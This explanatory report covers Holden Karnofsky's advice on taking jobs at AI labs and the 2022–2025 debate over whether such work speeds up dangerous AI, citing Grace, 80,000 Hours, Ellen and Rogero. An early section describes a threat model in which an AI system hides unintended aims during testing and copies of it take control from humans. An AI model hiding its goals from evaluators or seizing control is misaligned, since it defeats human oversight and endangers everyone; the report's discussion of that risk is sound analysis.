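# Karnofsky's advice on AI lab jobs and the dispute over speeding up AI

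## What Karnofsky advised about jobs at AI labs in 2023

Holden Karnofsky is a grantmaker and writer who has argued since 2021 that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, for better or worse. In February 2023, while he was co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, he published a guide to jobs for people who wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome. One entry covers ordinary jobs at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who takes such a job may strengthen a company that handles the technology more carefully than its rivals would, but may also help dangerous systems arrive sooner. Effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good) and others worried about AI have argued over these jobs for years, mostly on two online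 forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Safety work aims to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It includes alignment research (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and security against theft. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful or the lab more successful, so it includes recruiting and sales as well as training models. Critics of capabilities work fear acceleration, meaning that powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would and leaves less time to prepare.

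### Why speed might be dangerous

In 2007, before he turned to AI, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which had recommended about $2 billion in grants by mid-2023, according to *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. His blog is called Cold Takes because he usually leaves posts for a month or more before publishing them, according to its *About* page.

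The blog's main series is "most important century". In it Karnofsky argues that AI able to do everything humans do to advance science and technology could pack centuries of progress into months. This would be a form of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. 80,000 Hours described the series as partly an account of the worldview that guided Open Philanthropy's grants for the long-term future.

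Karnofsky wanted advanced AI to come later so that the measures for making it safe would have more time to mature. Developers train modern AI by trial and error, without much insight into what a system ends up aiming for. He thought a capable enough system might develop aims its makers never intended and hide them in testing, since good behaviour and the appearance of it look the same from outside. The system would not have to be cleverer than people, because software can be copied, and enough copies of a human-level system could outnumber humans and take control from them. The remedies he hoped for, such as alignment research, enforceable safety standards and strong security, were all at a very early stage in 2023.

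People who agree that the stakes are high can still disagree about whether to speed up an AI lab. Karnofsky distinguished a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from rushing, from a "competition" frame, in which what matters most is which government or company develops powerful AI first. Someone in the competition frame may want to speed up a lab whose leaders seem wise, which someone in the caution frame would consider harmful. Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, partly because speeding up a favoured organisation is lucrative and exciting, and partly because people are overconfident about who the good guys are. Both reasons apply to someone considering a job offer from an AI lab.

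The value of caution depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and specialists offered little guidance on this. Estimates of the danger ranged from below 5% to above 95% in an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk.

### The job guide

The guide, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, appeared on Cold Takes on 10 February 2023. Karnofsky listed eight kinds of work: safety research and engineering; information security; other roles at AI companies; government and the think tanks that advise it; politics; forecasting; "meta" careers, which help other people into useful jobs; and "low-guidance" projects that barely existed yet, such as working out safety standards. He expected the situation to change a lot from year to year.

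Lab jobs come under the first three of those headings. Karnofsky wanted more people in safety research, whether at a lab, a university or a nonprofit, and he named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as labs with alignment teams. He warned that work labeled safety research isn't necessarily helpful, and he suggested taking a day every few months to think about how it might help and how it might fail. He was just as keen on security. If a hostile state stole a powerful model, the care its makers had taken would matter little, and labs were struggling to hire good security staff. He thought it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment. He didn't raise the worry about acceleration for either kind of work, although he knew that some safety work also makes a product easier to sell.

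Karnofsky grouped all other lab jobs, from operations to product engineering, under "other jobs at AI companies". He was more hesitant about these, calling it "somewhat debatable/tricky" to take a role outside safety and security. Some people think such jobs do more harm than good, because they help companies push forward before people have paid much attention to the risks or prepared for them. Karnofsky found this "a pretty reasonable take" and credited it to Katja Grace, a researcher who had argued for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). He then gave three considerations on the other side.

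### Company X

The most important argument concerns an unnamed Company X that could become what Karnofsky called a successful, careful AI project: a lab that stays among the leaders and also puts reducing risk first. Such a lab would probably deploy powerful AI more carefully than others would, use it to automate alignment research, and make other decisions wisely as events unfold. Karnofsky wrote that "you could argue" that a person can therefore accept that Company X is speeding up AI, in the hope that it will make things go better. He added that this obviously depends on how one feels about Company X compared with its competitors.

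Karnofsky concedes at the outset that the work speeds up AI. He doesn't claim that it is harmless or that somebody else would have done it anyway. His case therefore rests on a comparison between companies, and anyone who accepts it has to believe four things. The company has to be near the front when the dangerous systems arrive, because it can't protect anyone if it has fallen behind. It has to stay careful under commercial pressure that it has not yet felt. A job-seeker has to be able to tell it apart from its rivals years ahead, mostly from public statements and word of mouth. And the good it does has to outweigh the preparation time that everybody else loses. The last condition is demanding because that time is lost whether or not the company lives up to its promise, while the benefit comes only if the other conditions hold.

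Karnofsky thought a careful lab could put great effort into tests for danger and warn the world if its own systems failed them. It could buy a rival, or trade a share of its profits for enough visibility and control to stop a dangerous release. It could also use its credibility as a leading company to lobby for enforced standards. He thought a dominant lab could do the most, but one of several leading labs could still achieve a lot by setting an example and making deals.

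Companies don't usually win markets by taking these careful actions, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the project he envisioned has "two arguably contradictory properties". A lab needs money, staff and credibility to lead, and it gets them by pursuing technology and profit aggressively. Most of the careful actions take effort away from both. He compared leading while being careful to walking a tightrope and wrote that it could be very hard in practice. The job guide gives no example of a lab that had managed it.

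His other two considerations, influence and learning, are more modest. A valued employee who watches the company's choices and speaks up about them can affect its leaders' incentives. Karnofsky thought this was useful alongside other reasons, but he generally advised against taking a job mainly for influence. Working at a lab also teaches people about AI, which may let them move to something else later. This benefit exists even at a careless company and goes to the employee, while everyone loses time if AI develops faster, so it is a weak reply to anyone worried about harm.

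Karnofsky told readers to expect that someone would think their work useless or harmful whatever they chose, and he gave the reasons in a footnote. One is the disagreement between the caution and competition frames. Another is that some people believe humanity is more or less doomed without a radical conceptual breakthrough in building safe AI, for reasons he said he didn't understand very well. They consider most of the jobs on his list close to useless, and any that speed up AI harmful, because those jobs leave less time for the breakthrough. Many other researchers consider the esoteric theory this group favours clearly useless. Other people dismiss the risks altogether and think it harmful to slow a technology that could improve lives.

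Karnofsky disclosed in an earlier footnote, attached to his list of labs with alignment teams, that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held shares in both. He did not repeat the disclosure beside the Company X argument, where a reader could easily have imagined Anthropic as Company X.

### His later answers

Ten days after the job guide, Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help* asked labs to avoid unnecessary hype and acceleration. His rule of thumb was that the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers they put out, the better. He thought more time would let more people understand the risks and let early safety work catch up, and that slower growth in investment might keep out incautious competitors. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at 10% or more, and found that possibility very scary.

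He also set out arguments for speeding up AI. A person who likes the present balance of power between countries may want transformative AI to come before it shifts. Delay may also create a "hardware overhang", in which the world has built up more computing power by the time a new system appears, so people can immediately run more copies of it. And, as in the Company X argument, it may be worth accelerating the whole field to improve one particular company's chance of success. Karnofsky called that last point a valid consideration. He thought acceleration was bad, but wrote that this was a best guess and not clear-cut.

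Karnofsky suggested that labs screen applicants and investors for people likely to support giving up a great deal of money for safety, for example by refusing to release a dangerous but very profitable system. A lab might someday have to make such a decision, and he thought it would be hard with angry employees asking about the value of their shares. If he was right, a safety-minded accountant does some good just by holding a job that might otherwise go to someone who would oppose the decision. But he wrote little about commercial success because he expected labs to pursue it by default, so a recruit who contributes only to that is helping where help is least needed. He said that more than one company had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but he chose not to name them.

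In March 2023 Karnofsky went on leave from Open Philanthropy to explore direct work on AI safety. That summer Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him about the labs, in an episode Wiblin and Harris published on 31 July. Karnofsky first reminded listeners that he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He said a successful and careful lab could fund safety research from its revenue, influence regulation, and employ the people best placed to design tests for dangerous systems. Later, he said, it would matter a great deal who had very powerful AI first, and whether they used it for safety or just to build the next model. He called his own position "not a ringing endorsement" and said that a lab bent on profit and winning takes the place of one that might have used the same money and talent well, and leaves everyone less time.

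Wiblin then raised a practical problem. Some safety-minded people wanted DeepMind to lead, some OpenAI and some Anthropic. If each group went to work for its favourite, the field would speed up and the safest lab might gain no advantage. Karnofsky agreed that this was "a genuinely really tough situation", but said all three labs might be better than the alternatives. He also suggested that the most popular lab might tend to be the right choice, in which case the result could still be good if 60% of people joined one lab, 30% another and 10% a third. Both replies address which labs end up ahead, but not Wiblin's other objection, that all three get faster. Karnofsky declined to recommend a lab and told listeners not to trust him if he did, because he had a conflict of interest.

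Karnofsky's view of roles outside safety, policy and security had changed little since February. He said they could be a great way to build skills, with big upsides and big downsides that depended on one's view of the company. He put more emphasis on fit. He thought an accountant who thrives and is ready to switch when a good opening appears had a higher expected impact than someone barely holding on to a job in alignment research.

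His next list, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), was narrower. The only openings he listed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were in alignment research and in "preparedness" or "responsible scaling", the teams that test models for dangerous abilities and tie the results to required safeguards. But he had worked largely from the 80,000 Hours job board, which tries to list only roles focused on AI risk, and he noted that the organisations on his list might have openings for generalists too, so the narrower list should not be read as a retreat from the Company X argument.

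The 2023 guide drew little discussion, although lab jobs were a contested choice and people who objected to them were arguing their case in other threads. By May 2024 the LessWrong copy had 24 points and no comments, according to the site's *Careers* listing, while a May 2023 post of career advice by the researcher Richard Ngo had 131 points and 24 comments. On the EA Forum, a reader asked Karnofsky what he would change in an old list of research questions, and he answered that he might reframe some of them.

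## The argument over lab jobs and faster AI, 2022 to 2024

Katja Grace, whom Karnofsky credited with the worry about ordinary lab jobs, argued for restraint in December 2022. She wrote that people who feared AI had mostly tried to work out how to build a safe version first, and had hardly considered trying to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Many of them accepted a weaker rule, that they shouldn't actively speed AI up. Turning down a lab job follows from that rule. Her list of ways to slow AI progress starts with not devoting one's life to it. The list goes on to more demanding steps, such as persuading other researchers to stop, moving money into less dangerous research and limiting the supply of computing power.

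The usual objection is that if careful people hold back, careless ones will win the race. Grace answered with some simple games. In a plain arms race, each side can spend one unit on building, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten units, so building pays whatever the other side does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. A player's expected result becomes:

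| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. On these payoffs, a side should build regardless of what its rival does only if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and should hold back regardless only if it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, and she noted that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the value of the research. A bigger loss lowers the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because a side that holds back still dies if its rival builds and destruction follows. So the games weaken the case for starting a race more than the case for joining one already under way.

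In another of Grace's models, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and each one's safety work is half as useful to the other as to itself. In her example, the rival ignores safety completely, and a system that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom. The other developer would have a 50% chance of finishing first if it also ignored safety, and no chance if it put all its effort into safety. Grace found that it should still choose safety, because its work gets the rival halfway to being safe. By the same reasoning, an engineer might do more good through research that every lab can use than by helping the best lab win. She claimed only that the answer depends on the numbers, and that racing is a much less obvious choice than people assume.

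Grace also doubted that having caring people inside a lab helps much. She argued that if superhuman systems will have bad values by default, it matters little how the people in the lab feel if they switch the systems on anyway. But she didn't dismiss the idea, writing "I'd still pay a lot to be in the room to try". Her support for slowing AI was tentative too. She thought that the less someone had thought about a clever plan, the more they should stick to what is robustly good. That makes turning down a lab job a sensible default, but it doesn't show that every lab job does harm.

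### Eleven anonymous answers

In his job guide on Cold Takes, Karnofsky referred readers who wanted the pros and cons to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, had asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and it published the 11 answers it received. It chose people who seemed well informed and whom it knew to disagree. The answers therefore give a good idea of the range of opinion, but not of how many experts hold each view.

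Expert 3 thought the harm from capabilities work far outweighs any benefit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. If it arrives well before anyone knows how to direct it, Expert 3 expected the most mistakenly optimistic developer to release something fatal. Some people reply that real alignment work has to wait for more capable systems to study. Expert 3 partly agreed, but argued that speed still hurts, using an example in which a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity lasts only 5 years after AGI arrives.

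If the work goes at a steady pace, researchers can solve half of the problem in those 5 years after AGI. They have to solve the other half before AGI, at the slower pace, which takes 10 years. If AGI is 10 years away, they finish just in time, but if somebody brings it forward by a year, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved at the end. Hiring more people may not close the gap, because Expert 3 had in mind work whose steps must be done in order. The conclusion depends heavily on the 5-year figure, because if humanity had 10 years after AGI, researchers could solve the whole problem then, however early AGI came.

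Expert 5 saw no plan for surviving AGI and objected most to spreading progress, whether by publishing methods, releasing models or making AI companies look profitable. But Expert 5 advised people to find a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research closed, rather than telling them to leave the industry. Expert 9 rejected the Company X argument, saying that people who speed up "friendly" developers so that the most safety-minded reach AGI first are "being extremely irresponsible". Expert 9 also believed that a few top researchers and engineers account for a large share of all progress, so each one who chooses safety over capabilities both advances safety and slows capabilities.

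Experts 8 and 10 thought one person's effect on the speed of AI progress was too small to decide the matter. Expert 10 agreed that acceleration is bad, but thought an engineer could easily outweigh it by strengthening an organisation that does good safety research or by building career capital (skills, contacts and reputation for later use). Expert 8 noted that roughly 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one recruit would enlarge the field by about 1 in 6,000. Expert 8 also thought that somebody worried about AI who became prominent in the field could influence its norms and organisations.

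If progress is proportional to headcount, one extra researcher adds a six-thousandth to what the field achieves in a year. A year has about 8,770 hours, so a year of that person's work makes AI arrive about 1.5 hours sooner. For someone 100 times as productive as the average, the kind of person Expert 9 worried about, the figure is about six days.

The calculation depends heavily on who counts. Many conference authors work on things that have little to do with the most capable models, and if only 600 of them mattered, the results would be 15 hours and two months. The calculation also omits the extra investment that a successful product attracts, the benefits of the job, including any safety work the person does later, and the effect on competitors, who may speed up in response or may lose a good recruit and slow down. Expert 8 thought that shortening the time to AGI now reduces safety only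 slightly. Expert 3 denied this, and if Expert 3 is right, even a small acceleration uses up time that nobody can replace.

Others wanted to know more about the job before judging it. Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project is harmful. They worried about work on the bottlenecks to AGI, especially cheaper ways to train large models that understand the world, and advised against such work unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. They also thought it mattered whether the lab publishes the results. Expert 6 thought students shouldn't worry, because hardly any student projects end up mattering.

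Expert 4 saw considerations of similar weight on both sides but leaned towards taking a capabilities role to learn, with precautions. They thought joining mainly to lobby colleagues about risk made sense only in a very senior post. Expert 1 also thought that what a junior engineer learns probably outweighs the harm, but warned against certain roles, usually senior ones, such as raising money for a lab or generating hype about its results. A junior engineer has little effect on a lab's speed or decisions, but anyone with enough power to change its decisions can usually speed it up too.

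### Whether to advertise the jobs

Expert 8 noted that the 1-in-6,000 argument doesn't cover big actors such as labs and funders. The argument is also a poor defence for a careers service that sends many people to the labs. 80,000 Hours gives advice and runs a job board, and it drew on the survey for a review of lab careers published in June 2023.

In that review 80,000 Hours called advancing capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but expected many roles that do so, especially junior ones, to be harmless or even beneficial. It advised against making the training of very large models more efficient, and was wary of marketing and fundraising, unless the reader felt "awesome" about the lab. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but wasn't sure that any of them was balancing success and caution well. A reader on the EA Forum asked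 how to choose between labs, since so much seemed to depend on it, and was told that there was no confident view to give.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (February 2024), Remmelt Ellen objected even to safety jobs at the three labs. Ellen thought safety researchers couldn't keep up with colleagues who were making models larger and connecting them to more of the world. Ellen also argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Managers under commercial pressure can order safety researchers to do other work, Ellen added, and a visible safety effort helps a lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

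If safety researchers can't keep up, their jobs are useless but not harmful. The argument that the jobs do harm rests mostly on the help researchers give to products and the reassurance they provide. If these effects outweighed the benefits of the research, the world would be safer if labs spent less on safety. That is a lot to accept without any estimate of how large the effects are.

Ellen's complaint about the job board was easier to act on. Nine months earlier, Ellen had written to 80,000 Hours about its listings at AI labs. It presented them as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, though some were for IT support or product work. 80,000 Hours removed one listing. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, now replied that working in a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs.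 Ellen answered that people click through from the board and apply without reading the review. Ellen also thought it was a mistake to treat working at a lab only as an individual choice, because if organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community might conclude that it had to start restricting them.

One commenter on LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion from replaceability, the argument that taking a job changes little because someone else would have done it. If a worried applicant stays away, the lab hires somebody a bit less skilled and less concerned about safety. The commenter therefore thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. Engineers may see projects that a lab doesn't show its safety staff, and colleagues can't dismiss an engineer's fears as easily as those of someone who works only on safety.

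### After the OpenAI resignations

80,000 Hours rewrote its review in August 2024. The new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, listed events at OpenAI that had made such jobs look riskier. In late 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Altman regained control after employees threatened to leave, then replaced the board. In spring 2024 several senior members of the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly hadn't provided it. OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

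OpenAI had also threatened to take away departing staff's equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped in May 2024 after a public outcry. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, noted that an earlier group of safety staff had probably left under such agreements, so their silence was not evidence that all was well.

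Raemon thought a few people with a clear plan and strong nerves might do good at OpenAI, but that a public job board was the wrong way to find them. A commenter objected that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, with people who cared less about safety. Raemon replied that the resignations suggested staff concerned about safety couldn't achieve much there, and guessed that joining did slight harm, close to none because OpenAI would otherwise hire someone else. 80,000 Hours kept listing safety and security jobs at OpenAI but changed the warnings beside them. Ellen pointed out that it was still advertising 33 jobs at Anthropic.

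80,000 Hours was more cautious about ordinary jobs in its rewritten 2024 review. In 2023 it had stressed that many capabilities roles were harmless. It now wrote that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up the arrival of transformative AI, and it advised readers to avoid jobs in sales, design, human resources and operations as well. It kept the exception for people who feel "awesome" about a company's leadership. It also doubted that OpenAI would reliably put safety first, and it told readers to trust actions that required a sacrifice over statements.

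It still considered some safety roles at the labs among the most valuable jobs anywhere, and thought security work worthwhile even at an irresponsible company. It also cited an outside scorecard, AI Lab Watch, that ranked Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks. It recommended Karnofsky's advice to AI companies, and in a footnote it disclosed his marriage and the fact that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was its largest funder. Its advice was therefore not fully independent of Karnofsky's circle.

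80,000 Hours found replaceability a weak defence. A job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High pay and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so another good candidate probably increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also saw a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even when somebody else would do it. Replaceability also weakens the case for joining. If the runner-up would do nearly the same work, the 1.5 hours in the illustration shrink towards zero, but so does the recruit's contribution to a careful lab's success. The recruit still brings different beliefs to the job and gains career capital, so a defence based on replaceability has to rely on those two benefits.

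It took hardware overhang, which Karnofsky had also raised, more seriously. If computing power builds up while AI research slows down, the final stages of AI development may go faster, leaving researchers less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study. OpenAI had made the related argument that releasing AI early and often gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours remarked that Altman was meanwhile pursuing large ventures to expand computing power, which cast doubt on his sincerity but did not refute the general argument.

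Ellen had also questioned the general argument, saying that the labs had bought enough AI chips to cause a shortage, which encouraged manufacturers to make more. The argument works best when the demand for chips comes from elsewhere, because if the labs drive most of it, slowing them down also slows the growth in computing power, and little overhang builds up.

### How the job changes the person

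The case for joining a lab to do good later depends on the person still wanting to do so. Expert 4 could easily imagine someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems, and ends up thinking the risk is overblown without ever having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 1 had seen people at such labs come to believe that alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Both recommended time or friendships outside the labs. These are impressions, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

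80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that the danger was shrinking because the labs were taking the risks more seriously. By 2024 it was paying more attention to money. Lab salaries are high, and the usual packages reward people for staying, at least in the first few years, so some employees leave later than they think they should. A stake in the company can also put off future employers that value independence, such as governments and outside testers, which reduces the career capital that made the job attractive. 80,000 Hours advised people to keep savings and friends outside the company and to ask constantly whether they could still quit.

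LessWrong members Ben and Lawrence discussed a stricter safeguard in *Debate* (2024). They had assigned themselves sides at random, so each made the best arguments they could find, not necessarily ones they believed. Ben, who had to defend working at the labs, suggested that a recruit publish a list of red lines before starting and appoint a personal board of three people outside the company. The board would check in every quarter, and the recruit would promise to resign if two of its members said to. Ben argued that a lab's refusal to hire someone on those terms would be a sign that nobody could ethically work there.

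Ben also suggested that people who oppose what an organisation is doing may be right to work inside it, but only while together they supply less than about 5% of its resources. Beyond that, the organisation starts to depend on its opponents. No individual could tell from their own case whether that limit had been reached. Lawrence, on the other side, doubted that many people would make such promises or keep them. Lawrence also thought that fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined labs for safety reasons could have justified it on Ben's grounds. Lawrence had no data for that number, but thought someone could and should test the idea of a personal board.

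## Karnofsky's 2025 case for working at Anthropic and the replies to it

Karnofsky did not return to running Open Philanthropy after his leave. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he announced that he was moving to that think tank because his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He would study there which AI abilities could lead to a catastrophe and how to spot them early. He joined Anthropic around January 2025 and gave his reasons in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025 and released that October.

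Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of more advanced AI and reports to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Much of his work concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy on how it handles catastrophic risks as its models grow stronger. He also works out which threats the company should guard against and helps set its security priorities. He hoped to persuade the company to plan for the risk of a few people using AI to seize power. This is safety work, so his job isn't the kind he called debatable in 2023. But his argument for working at Anthropic applies to all its staff, including lawyers and salespeople.

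### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky said many people think it is inherently unethical to work at a company racing to build AI. He thought they had in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. In Grace's plain arms race, for example, both sides build and end up worse off than if they had agreed not to.

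Karnofsky accepts that people should hold back in a situation like that, just as they shouldn't litter. He denies that AI is such a situation, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others, he suspects, would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. These developers would rather everyone raced than everyone stopped, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to stop. He expects that they would celebrate if Anthropic dropped out, and that they would find recruiting easier.

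Some decision theorists would instead ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as Karnofsky does made the same choice. He thought this didn't help the case for leaving either, because the developers who are determined to race don't reason as he does.

He then imagined that everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining developers would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thought the overall result would be bad. This partly answers Ellen's point about what a whole community could do by refusing lab jobs.

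Karnofsky gave no figures for the estimate. He said the slowdown would come mainly from losing people who do capabilities work out of concern for safety, so he accepts that these people speed AI up and disputes only how much. The amount is plausibly small if about five labs are close together, since four would remain if one left. But Wiblin had asked whether the remaining labs might also feel less pressure and take fewer risks. Karnofsky replied that the lost labour would be most of the effect, but he did not explain why losing a strong competitor would matter so little.

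Wiblin then suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have described the past better. In 2019 the main developers were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. The leaders of all three were then much more worried than the typical developer is now, so one company's decision to slow down might have led the others to do the same. Karnofsky called this "directionally true". He agreed that a mass exit ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, but thought the effect would still have been moderate. He thought some people who professed concern hadn't meant it, and that others would soon have noticed what AI could do. A delay would also have been less useful then, because people were doing little with the time.

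This concession matters for judging Anthropic, whose founders entered the race in the period Wiblin described. If restraint could have spread among three worried companies, starting another competitor may have helped make restraint unworkable. Karnofsky's argument could then be right about taking a job there in 2025 but still be a poor defence of the decisions that led up to that point.

Wiblin also wondered whether the leaders of other companies were privately more frightened than they admitted. Karnofsky thought he knew enough about what they said in different settings to doubt it, and said it would surprise him if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China. He agreed that if the leading companies were all going ahead only because the others might, they should be able to solve that problem. His case depends on at least a couple of developers being willing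 to go ahead regardless of what the others do.

### What a leading lab can do

A person needs a reason to join even if leaving achieves little. Karnofsky gave three ways a company with very powerful or popular models can reduce risk.

Karnofsky argued that a company like Anthropic can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. He compared this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. His example from Anthropic was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work to get them to function at all, and then to make them affordable. He also mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It spread throughout the industry, but he acknowledged that some people see it as a commercial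 improvement and not a safety measure.

A company can also compete by being responsible. If talented people prefer careful companies, other companies have to become more careful to hire them. Karnofsky therefore suggested that eight or nine out of ten highly talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can. The other one or two might go where colleagues share their concerns less. If most people who care about safety went to the worst companies, being careful would become a disadvantage in hiring.

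The third way is to inform the world. A company can publish what it learns from how people use its models and how the models behave in tests. This works even if no competitor copies the company.

Wiblin asked what good a careful company does if the most reckless one determines the outcome. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic would make little difference if nobody else adopted its measures. If several leading companies did, he expected their AI systems to help detect and stop dangerous ones, much as the police usually keep crime under control despite having to follow more rules than criminals. He thought the side with 90% of the resources, or even 70%, would probably win. He treated biological weapons as a possible exception, since defence against them may be much harder than attack. He also said there would be a problem if the less responsible companies weren't behind.

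All three ways require Anthropic to stay near the front of the field without devoting all its resources to staying there. Karnofsky said that a few years earlier he had been unsure any company could do this, but that Anthropic was now doing it. He added that "this may not last", and that he didn't know whether Anthropic would still be a leading company in a few years.

Wiblin asked when Anthropic should stop. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. A pause might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or those companies might dismiss it and carry on. He also thought companies shouldn't promise to pause alone while their competitors continue. He wanted Anthropic's next RSP to drop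 such commitments, and the 2026 version did.

### His doubts and his financial interest

Karnofsky did not think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic, or that good work happens only there. His own case was unusual because he is married to Anthropic's president. Nonprofits can offer neutrality, but nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked.

He was also very unsure whether any one person's work on AI does good in the long run. An alignment method might give people false confidence, or help a dictator control an army of machines. Wiblin suggested that the chance of doing good rather than harm might be 51%, and Karnofsky thought it was lower than that, though still above half. He was more confident about the combined effect of many people working on different things. If 10,000 people each had an independent 51% chance of doing good, with effects of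 equal size, there would be about a 98% chance that more of them did good than harm. But people who join the same company for the same reason don't have independent chances, because if Anthropic turns out to be harmful, many of them will have been wrong for the same reason.

Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. He asked whether so much money might distort Karnofsky's judgement. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money and had made many decisions that showed it, but he didn't expect people to believe him. "I don't think people should trust me in general," he said. He said they should consider what he might know and what might bias him, as they should with anyone. In a forum comment, Karnofsky declined to give the exact size of his wife's holdings.

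Karnofsky's interest in the company does not make his argument wrong, and parts of it can be checked without trusting him. Anyone can look for evidence that other developers would race regardless. His claim that Anthropic ultimately cares most about safety is harder to check. He advised people to compare many of the company's decisions with those of its competitors and not to rely on a single promise or on its unusual governance. He thought public information was enough for this, but acknowledged that knowing the founders very well gave him an advantage. He said that people who couldn't reach a judgement could do useful safety work without trusting any AI company.

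### Rogero's case for staying out

Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. His *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* appeared in June 2025, before the interview, so it addresses the general case for lab jobs rather than Karnofsky's version. When promising software engineers ask him whether they should work at a leading lab, he always says no.

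Rogero thinks the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe. Like Ellen, he argues that most of their safety work helps further progress or serves as an excuse for it. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as a breakthrough that made chatbots marketable. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important research, but thinks the pressure to build stronger models outweighs that work.

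He has some sympathy for people who want to stay inside a lab so that they can raise the alarm, but he gives three reasons to doubt the plan:

- Labs know about the risk of leaks and will probably keep the most important information for senior staff, whom a new recruit is unlikely to outrank.
- A whistleblower usually gets only one chance. The law may prevent the company from firing them, but it can move them away from sensitive work, so they may wait too long for the right moment.
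- There may be no single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders. Rogero thinks the labs' recklessness is already obvious, yet it hasn't persuaded most policymakers or the public to stop them.

These doubts apply to an employee acting against the company's wishes. Karnofsky's third way relies on the company itself publishing what it finds, which avoids the first two problems if its leaders are willing. The third problem remains, because a company's warning may also fail to persuade anyone, as Karnofsky recognised when he discussed pausing.

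Rogero wrote that the most reckless developer sets the pace, and concluded that careful people can't slow AI down by staying. Karnofsky starts from a similar premise but concludes that they achieve little by leaving. They differ more over what else those people could do. Rogero thinks many policymakers are privately worried and that a crisis could make a global halt possible, so he directs people to policy groups and independent safety organisations. Karnofsky also thinks only government action could make the risk really low, and said that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause. But he found the political climate unpromising and thought slightly too many people were already working on policy.

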